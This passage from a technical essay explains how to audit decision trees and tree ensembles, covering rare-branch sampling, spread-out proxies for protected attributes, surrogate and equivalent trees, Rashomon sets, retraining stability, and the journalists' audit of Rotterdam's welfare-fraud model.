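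A developer can also plan for the audit before training. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) restricts training to "large-spread" ensembles, for which the time to check an input grows only slightly faster than the size of the model. Faster checking may be worth some loss of accuracy to a lender that has to prove a property of every new version.

### Rare branches and the limits of sampling

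Running the model on random cases is much simpler than verifying it, but random cases seldom reach rare branches. If one applicant in 10,000 takes a faulty branch, the chance that 10,000 random tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, of which only three or so would be expected to reach the branch.

A single tree gives every case at a leaf the same prediction, so three cases are enough to show what it does there. To learn how often that prediction is right, the reviewer needs many more cases, all with known outcomes. Suppose 30 new cases reach a leaf and the prediction is right every time. The highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 9.5%, so the leaf may still be wrong about one time in ten. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 cases per leaf without an error,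 or about 1.5 million cases for a tree with 4,985 leaves.

When thousands of leaves are tested, some inaccurate ones will also pass by chance. If each of those 4,985 leaves were wrong 9.5% of the time, about 250 of them would get through 30 tests without a mistake. Rechecking the leaves on the training examples can't reliably identify these, because the program chose each leaf's prediction to fit those examples.

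A reviewer can test the rare leaves as a group. Suppose the leaves with fewer than 30 recent cases together receive 6% of applicants. If 300 random cases from this group contain no errors, the group's error rate is probably below 1%. A leaf that receives 0.5% of the group's cases could still be wrong every time, so the reviewer should look individually at the leaves where a mistake would do most harm. The lender can then prune a doubtful branch, so that its applicants end at a leaf with more cases, or send them to a loan officer.

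A model can easily violate a rule where there are hardly any data. Only four of Kumar's 7,291 sites were both more than 2.5 kilometres from an open face and exposed to shaking below 0.35 g. The ground had not slid at any of them, yet the solver found a point in that range where the unconstrained model predicted sliding. An error like this would barely affect overall accuracy.

The audit's final record should list the leaves with too few cases to test, the queries that ran out of time, the version of the model, and the range of inputs that each proof covers. Kumar's proofs, for example, cover a fixed range for each feature. They guarantee nothing about sites outside those ranges, including two of the 7,291 sites.

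### Proxies spread over many branches

If a model doesn't use a protected attribute, checking that attribute finds nothing, even though other features may carry much the same information. In a large structure, different branches can use different features as proxies for the attribute, so that no single unit looks important.

Suppose a tree first divides applicants by type of job into three equal branches, each with the same mix of groups A and B. It refuses people from certain postcodes in the first branch, people who went to certain schools in the second, and people who have moved recently in the third. In each branch, the test refuses 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The overall gap in refusal rates is 20 percentage points, although each feature decides only a third of the cases. If the lender removes the postcode test and treats everyone in the first branch alike, the gap is still about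 13 points. Retraining the tree without postcodes might bring in a fourth proxy for group membership.

In a boosted ensemble, many small effects can act on the same person. If twenty related features each multiply the odds of refusal by 1.1, changing one hardly affects the odds, but all twenty together multiply them by 6.7.

If a reviewer knows the group of each person in a sample, they can calculate exactly how much each "refuse" leaf in a single tree contributes to the gap in refusals. For each leaf, they subtract the share of group B that ends there from the share of group A that does. The differences sum to the overall gap. In the example, each of the three leaves contributes about 6.7 points, so removing one test won't be enough. For an ensemble, the reviewer can change all the related features together and score everyone again. Both calculations help the reviewer decide where to look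 for a legitimate explanation of the gap, but they can't establish whether there is one.

### Smaller substitute trees

Another way to make a large structure readable is to train a small tree to imitate it. The small tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the original. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a program that grows the small tree one unit at a time. Examples usually run short deep in a tree, so whenever a branch needs more, the program generates new inputs that would reach that branch and uses the original model to label them.

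In all 12 comparisons that Bastani and colleagues tabulate, the substitutes matched the originals more closely than ordinary trees of the same kind did, though fidelity varied a lot. In one task, controlling a simulated car on a hill, the substitute chose the same action as the original 81.3% of the time. The substitutes also changed from one run to the next. With 20,000 made-up examples per unit, two substitutes for the same model of diabetes risk shared 67% of their units on average, compared with 25% for an older method. A reader therefore shouldn't attach much importance to any one unit.

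Higher fidelity usually requires a larger tree. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2024) observe in *DeforestVis* that substitute trees quickly become deep when they have to imitate a complex model closely. Their tool instead uses a weighted vote of one-unit trees, which is easier to display but is again an ensemble. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) offers the user several trees within a limit on the number of units. A solver checks that no similar tree improves fidelity or readability without worsening the other. This method shows the trade-off but does not determine how much fidelity is enough.

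How closely the substitute must match the original depends on the property being checked. Suppose a lender promises to refuse at most 1% of applicants with guarantors, and the substitute refuses 0.2% of them. If the substitute and the original disagree on 0.5% of these applicants, the original refuses at most 0.7%, so the promise holds. If they disagree on 5%, the original might refuse as many as 5.2%. The lender has to measure disagreement among applicants with guarantors specifically, because a substitute that agrees with the original on 99% of all applicants could still disagree with it on a fifth of a group that makes up 5% of them.

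A substitute with less than 100% fidelity can't prove that the original model follows a rule never to refuse certain applicants. But it can still help a reviewer find possible violations, because the reviewer can take any applicant for whom the substitute breaks the rule and run them through the original model.

Some substitutes are exact. *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) converts a whole ensemble into a single graph or tree that gives the same answer for every input. In a small example about irises, four trees with a total of 11 units become a graph with two. Converting a large ensemble can take a great deal of computation, although Murtovi's methods make it more than ten times faster than before. The conversion only has to be done once, and later queries are quick. The graph may still be far too large to read, but a program can query it with no doubt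 that its answers match the ensemble's.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used boosted trees to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The version used in 2020 and 2021 had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, so it had up to 4,500 units, slightly more than the full twelve-level tree. It used 315 features to give each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year.

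Outsiders rarely get to examine such a model. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the code of a web page that showed charts.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the journalists tested each feature in two ways. First they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women, and counted how many people in each group scored in the top tenth. Then they changed the feature itself. For gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and scored both. The first comparison includes the effects of everything that tends to go with being a woman, while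 the second isolates the effect of the gender feature.

The two methods gave different answers. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data as a whole. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of high scorers was only 1.09 times the normal share, so most of the effect came from features correlated with being a parent. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, so other features had been offsetting part of the effect.

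A proxy can be spread over many features of a model. About 20 features in this one recorded something about language, which in the Netherlands is closely related to ethnic background. People who had not met the Dutch language requirement were just over 1.5 times as likely to get a high score as people who had met it 720 days earlier. When Braun and colleagues changed all the features about Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch.

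Age influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher. According to PS News (2023), the city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. But checking the support showed that only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have contained about 880.

The journalists couldn't try every combination of 315 features, so they built profiles from features already known to raise the score. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man. An exhaustive search might have found worse combinations, and newer verifiers have handled larger ensembles. But sex or language could clearly alter a result, so the important question was how much they altered the results of real people. Scoring modified copies of the data answers that better than finding one extreme pair.

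Braun and colleagues describe gaps in the audit. They didn't know which people had committed fraud, so they couldn't compare the model's error rates for different groups. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so the journalists' threshold for a high score was probably above the one the city used. Changing one feature at a time also created some unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. Artificial data designed to resemble the training data gave mostly similar results.

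Rotterdam could have done much of this itself before anyone outside asked for the model. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases in advance by examining the categories it fed into the model. One feature recorded the language people spoke as a number, and the city admitted that it didn't know what the code 0 meant. The city's software included a script to test whether the model gave high scores to too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

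## Choosing among trees that predict equally well

Swapping the loan tree's two units, so that it tests for a guarantor first, changes no decisions. It shortens the route for the applicant who earns 32,000 and has a guarantor, but it lengthens others. For example, someone who earns 55,000 and has no guarantor now goes through two tests instead of one.

A route therefore depends partly on how someone happened to write the tree. Training programs usually return only one tree, even when others would have predicted equally well.

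### Different trees, same decisions

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls two trees predictively equivalent if they give the same prediction for every possible input. The order of the tests still matters. If a clerk forgot to record an applicant's income, the original loan tree stops at unit 1, while the reversed tree can still grant the loan to anyone with a guarantor. Order also affects cost. Suppose checking an income costs £1, checking a guarantor costs £10, and half of all applicants earn at least 40,000 and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. Testing income first costs £6 per applicant on average, and testing the guarantor first costs £10.50.

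Order can also distort measures of a feature's importance. Gini importance, a common measure, adds up how much each feature's tests reduce the mixture of classes. In the same example, a quarter of the applicants are refused, so the Gini impurity starts at 0.375. The first test lowers it by 0.125 and the second by 0.25, whichever feature comes first. The guarantor is therefore twice as important as income in the original tree and half as important in the reversed one. In an experiment by McTavish and colleagues, the outcome depended equally on ten features, while two others had no effect. They trained three equivalent trees on the same data, changing only the random seed, which the program uses to make arbitrary choices. The importance of each feature varied widely between the trees, and one of the ten useful features scored close to zero.

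The researchers recognise equivalent trees by rewriting each one as a minimal list of rules, using the Quine-McCluskey method from the 1950s. Both loan trees become "grant if income is at least 40,000 or there is a guarantor". The list doesn't depend on the order of the tests, so it works better when values are missing. When the researchers deleted half of all feature values at random, they could settle 2.4 to 3.9 times as many predictions with the rules as by following the route through the tree.

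Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found a weakness in this test. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, they give a function of four yes/no features that has two different minimal lists, each with four rules. If two trees compute this function and the program picks a different list for each, it will wrongly report that the trees differ. It can't make the opposite mistake. McTavish and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring sorted input and a program that always makes the same choices, and their proof is correct under those conditions. The objection is that nobody has formally shown that the software they use always makes the same choices.

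Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also give a simpler test that needs no list of rules:

1. Take a route from the first tree and a route from the second that end in different predictions.
2. Check whether any input could follow both. If one could, the trees are not equivalent.
3. Repeat for every such pair. If no input can follow both routes in any pair, the trees are equivalent.

The two loan trees have four such pairs. For example, "income at least 40,000, grant" in the original conflicts with "no guarantor, income below 40,000, refuse" in the reversed tree, because no income satisfies both. Each of the other three pairs also contains a contradiction, so the trees are equivalent.

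The new test's running time grows at most with the cube of the trees' size. On trees with 1,203 units and leaves, it took 3.7 seconds. The researchers stopped the older method after 150,000 seconds, nearly 42 hours, on a tree with 45 units and leaves. They had designed these trees to be as hard as possible for the older method, which may be adequate for small trees. The new test is fast for single-feature units but not for linear units in general. The tree that refuses only applicants with exactly 100 points shows why, since checking whether it is equivalent to a tree that grants every loan means checking whether it ever refuses anyone.

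### Different decisions, similar accuracy

Trees that disagree about some applicants can still be about equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, make the idea precise by giving each tree T a score, where lower is better:

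Obj(T) = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 30% of examples, for a score of 0.35. With ε at 5%, the limit is 0.3675, so a tree with four leaves qualifies if it misclassifies no more than 32.75%.

With ten yes/no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees with up to four levels. TreeFARMS, the program by Xin and colleagues, can still often find the whole Rashomon set because it discards most trees in bulk. When it has fixed some of a tree's leaves, it adds up their errors and the penalty for the number of leaves so far. If the total is over the limit, completing the tree cannot bring it back under, so the program discards every tree that contains those leaves.

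The set itself can still be huge. For data on reoffending from the COMPAS investigation, a tolerance of 15% and a small penalty on leaves gave 10¹² trees. Many of these are the same function written differently. McTavish and colleagues counted the duplicates in smaller sets, with trees of at most three levels and scores within 0.02 of the best:

| Data | Trees in the set | After removing pointless last tests | Different functions |
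|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Shopping coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

The last test on a branch is pointless if both of its leaves give the same prediction. Even if trees that make identical predictions are counted only once, someone who asks for "the" tree for predicting reoffending gets one of about 2,000, and any two of these predict differently for at least some possible people.

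Nobody can read 2,000 trees, so it helps to see the best ones first. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lists trees from best to worst score. For each possible first test, the program keeps a sorted list of the best subtrees for each branch. In one example, the best subtree on each side scores 0.10, for a total of 0.20. Replacing one of them with the second-best subtree on its side gives a total of 0.42 or 0.50, depending on the side, so the program lists the 0.42 tree next and saves the other for later. A user can stop after the first hundred trees and know that none of the others is better. The program is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS.

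A lender can then look for a tree with fewer leaves, one that doesn't use postcodes, or one with a smaller gap in refusal rates between groups. It could also use this freedom to pick the tree that looks best to a regulator, so it should record its criteria before seeing the candidates.

### What retraining does to an explanation

When many trees are almost equally good, small changes in the data can determine which one a program returns. Suppose the program starts the tree with the test that sorts the most applicants correctly. Out of 1,000 applicants, an income test gets 702 right and a savings test gets 700. If three new applicants arrive whom only the savings test sorts correctly, the program starts with the savings test instead, by 703 to 702. Both branches then receive different applicants, so every unit below may change too.

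Breiman reported in 2001 that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a very different tree with almost the same test error. Greedy training is one cause, but the best tree of a given size can also change when another tree is almost as accurate. Suppose it changes when someone removes 20 of 1,000 examples. The removal can erase at most 20 of the new tree's mistakes and can't add any to the old tree's, so the new tree made at most 20 more mistakes than the old one on the full data. It was therefore already within two percentage points of the best. Xin and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to find the Rashomon sets for smaller samples inside the set for the full data. The sets also vary with the sample. For breast cancer, the figure of 24,052 trees is an average over five training samples, with a spread of about 9,000.

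When retraining changes a route, the effect on someone who has the old explanation depends on whether the new tree is equivalent to the old one. If it is, only the order of the tests has changed. A letter that quoted the route may now seem inconsistent with a neighbour's letter, but a minimal sufficient reason drawn from all the features stays correct.

If the new tree makes different decisions, the old explanation is still a true account of the old decision. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", so the lender has to keep the old version and can't explain past refusals with the new one. Advice about future applications, however, can become wrong. Suppose the refused applicant was told that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, but the retrained loan tree raises the threshold to 42,000. If the applicant gets a pay rise to 41,000 and applies again,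 they will be refused again.

The reason in the old letter, "income below 40,000 and no guarantor", still guarantees a refusal under the new tree, so a lender that rechecks only its reasons would miss the problem. It also has to test the advice, by searching the new tree for any "refuse" leaf that someone could reach after following it. Here the search shows that people earning between 40,000 and 42,000 without a guarantor would still be refused. The lender could honour the old threshold for them, or put an expiry date on the advice in its letters.

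### Ways to build a tree that is easier to read

Optimal sparse trees, the kind Rudin recommends, minimise the same combination of errors and leaves that defines a Rashomon set. One shortcut, which Arslan and colleagues also use, makes the search fast enough for small trees by counting in advance how many examples of each class have each feature and each pair of features. If 300 refused applicants have savings and 120 of those also have debts, then 180 have savings without debts. Subtractions like this give the errors of every possible two-level tree without another pass through the data.

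Even in a tree with few leaves, one route can test many features. In *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) therefore count the distinct features on each route rather than the leaves, so several tests on income count as one feature. Their program grows a tree much as CART does, but multiplies a test's impurity by 0.97 if its feature is already on the route. Because lower impurity is better, this slightly favours reusing features. In data on faulty motors, a large leaf in the CART tree needs conditions on three measurements. A leaf in the new tree with the same class and about as many examples only needs one measurement to be between −0.01 and 0.03.

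Across 20 data sets, with trees of at most six levels, the average number of features on an example's route fell from 3.97 to 2.93. Accuracy averaged 82.3%, compared with 82.2% for CART, but this near-tie hides larger differences:

| Data | Accuracy, CART | Accuracy, short explanations | Features, CART | Features, short explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4.29 | 1.45 |
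| Faulty motors | 80.1% | 87.4% | 4.03 | 2.94 |
| Poker hands | 55.0% | 52.9% | 4.30 | 1.80 |
| Printed letters | 47.9% | 44.9% | 5.50 | 3.34 |

Without the motor data, CART would be ahead by about 0.3 points on average. For a lender, the first row is the most encouraging, since the explanations become two-thirds shorter with no loss of accuracy. These routes can still contain redundant features, so the lender should also remove those.

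With cascading trees, the explanation for a "yes" can leave out some of the tests the input went through. Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac (2020), in *Succinct Explanations with Cascading Decision Trees*, train a tree of at most three levels and accept a "yes" only from leaves where at least 80% of the examples are positive. They remove the positive examples that those leaves catch, train another small tree on the rest, and repeat until a tree has no such leaf. A new input goes through the trees in order until one gives a "yes", and the explanation is the input's path through that tree alone. The earlier trees can be left out because a "yes" from any of them would have led to the same answer.

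For loans, the first tree could test only income and the second only whether the applicant has a guarantor. The applicant on 32,000 would then get the explanation "has a guarantor". But a refused applicant has to fail every tree, so the method gives no short explanation for a refusal. A lender that wants one would need to train the cascade to detect refusals instead, which Zhang and colleagues say is easy.

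| Data | Tests in the explanation, ordinary tree | Tests, cascade | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Accuracy, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.66 | 1.99 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Radar signals | 2.69 | 1.42 | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Sonar signals | 3.81 | 1.94 | 74.3% | 66.2% |
| Failed software builds | 2.31 | 2.18 | 90.5% | 90.6% |

Zhang and colleagues say the method keeps accuracy high overall. The sonar result is a clear exception, although it is uncertain because the test sets had only 42 examples each. On the breast cancer data, accuracy rose slightly because there were fewer false alarms, but the average number of malignant tumours missed rose from 4.0 to 5.6 out of about 42. A hospital would probably not accept more missed tumours for explanations that are shorter by less than one test.

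Another approach makes each unit more capable but still has it test only one feature. A fever clinic might want to separate patients whose temperature is between 36 and 38 degrees from everyone else. This takes two ordinary units, one for each limit. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let one unit do it with a learned curve that assigns each value of the feature to a branch. To build the curve, their program grows a small tree on that feature alone to divide the feature's values into ranges. It then moves one range at a time between the branches as long as this separates the classes better. In a made-up example, two such units replace six ordinary ones.

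They compared several kinds of tree on 26 data sets, with at most six levels:

| Kind of tree | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SPLIT (near-optimal sparse trees) | 80.3% |
| Short explanations (Souza and colleagues) | 85.1% |
| CART | 85.2% |
| DPDT (ordinary thresholds, less greedy training) | 86.2% |
| Learned curves, two branches per unit | 86.3% |
| Learned curves, up to three branches per unit | 87.8% |

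Learned curves do best, but with two branches their advantage over DPDT is only 0.1 points, or 0.6 after a further round of training. With three branches, a tree of six levels can have 729 leaves instead of 64, so some of the gain from a third branch probably comes from size. SPLIT's low score is surprising because it aims at the best possible tree. Such methods often need continuous features cut into ranges beforehand, which can lose useful thresholds. SPLIT also penalises leaves, so its trees may be smaller than the others, and a comparison that limits only depth doesn't account for that.

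Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a curve can be harder to read than a threshold, and they haven't tested the trees on people. A unit that outputs yes for incomes of 18,000 to 21,000 and above 34,000 is easy to draw but hard to justify to an applicant. These units are less of a problem for an auditor because each test still concerns one feature. A program can therefore describe every leaf by listing the values it allows for each feature, and search the tree much as before.

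Linear units can also make a tree shallower, but each one may use dozens of features, and their weights are ambiguous when the features are correlated. Allowing only two features per unit is a compromise that lets a reader plot the boundary as a line on a chart. On the 23 data sets where they could run this method, Upadhya and Cohen measured an average accuracy of 89.6%, and 91.4% when they replaced the line with a curved or stepped boundary.

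### Where small trees fall short

Most of these comparisons support part of Rudin's case. On tables of meaningful features, a builder can often shorten the explanations while losing at most a percentage point of accuracy, and sometimes none. But the comparisons are mainly with CART, so they show that one readable tree can match another, not that it can match an ensemble. The limit of six levels also greatly reduces accuracy on some tasks. Under that limit, CART recognised fewer than half of the printed letters. The single tree in Breiman's tests, which presumably had many more leaves, did far better, and the random forest did better still.

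Images are harder still when the features are raw pixels. A single pixel means little, and moving a handwritten 7 slightly to the left changes many pixels without changing the digit. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Learning a Tree of Neural Nets*, compare error rates on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

| Model | Levels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CART, single-feature units | 12 | 12.5% |
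| CART, linear units | 12 | 11.0% |
| One linear classifier, no tree | – | 7.8% |
| Linear units, a linear classifier at each leaf | 4 | 4.1% |
| Linear units, a small neural network at each leaf | 2 | 0.67% |
| LeNet5, a neural network | – | 0.67% |

The two CART trees do worse than a single linear classifier, although one of them uses linear units. The four-level tree does much better, partly because of its leaves and partly because it was trained with the same method as the clothing classifier discussed earlier. The two-level tree performs as well as LeNet5 with about a twentieth of the parameters. It is a good way to make a network smaller, but each image passes through only two decisions before a neural network chooses the digit. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán concede that such trees are less interpretable than traditional ones.

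An accurate model can keep the shape of a tree without being as readable as one. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (Rodríguez-Salas, 2025) turns each branch of a tree ensemble into one neuron of a network. The network matches or beats XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on most of 28 data sets, and the paper describes it as interpretable. A reader can see which features feed each neuron and which classes it supports. But the network doesn't keep the trees' thresholds, so a reader can't find a rule like "income at least 40,000" or tell an applicant how much more income they would need.

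### Checks before approval

Accuracy alone doesn't measure how stable a tree is. Suppose a lender retrains its tree and accuracy on 1,000 test applicants goes from 70.1% to 70.3%. The new tree may have changed only two decisions, or 40, correcting 21 mistakes and making 19 new ones. A reviewer can find out which with the following checks, and should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

1. **Look for a simpler tree.** List the near-optimal trees, remove equivalent ones, and see whether any has fewer leaves or avoids a doubtful feature. Choose on one set of applicants and measure accuracy on another, because the best of 2,000 similar trees on any one set will owe some of its score to luck.
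2. **Measure size as applicants experience it.** Reduce each applicant's route to a minimal reason and count the features. An average of three can hide a group that needs nine, so also report the figure that covers 95% of applicants, and the longest reason.
3. **Retrain on slightly different data.** Leave out a random 2% of the training examples, train again, and repeat this 20 times. Record how many test applicants get a different decision each time. The number of units that stay the same is a poor measure, because equivalent trees may have few units in common.
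4. **Test old explanations on the new trees.** For each retrained tree, count how many reasons no longer guarantee the decision and how many pieces of advice no longer work.
5. **Compare each new version with the one in use.** If the two are equivalent, keep the old one, so that routes don't change for no reason. If they differ, use the pairs of conflicting routes to list which kinds of applicant are affected.

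The third check also identifies the applicants whose result depends most on chance. If 11 of the 20 retrained trees would grant someone a loan and nine would refuse it, a short, correct explanation of the chosen tree's decision will make the case look more clear-cut than it is, so a loan officer should decide that application.
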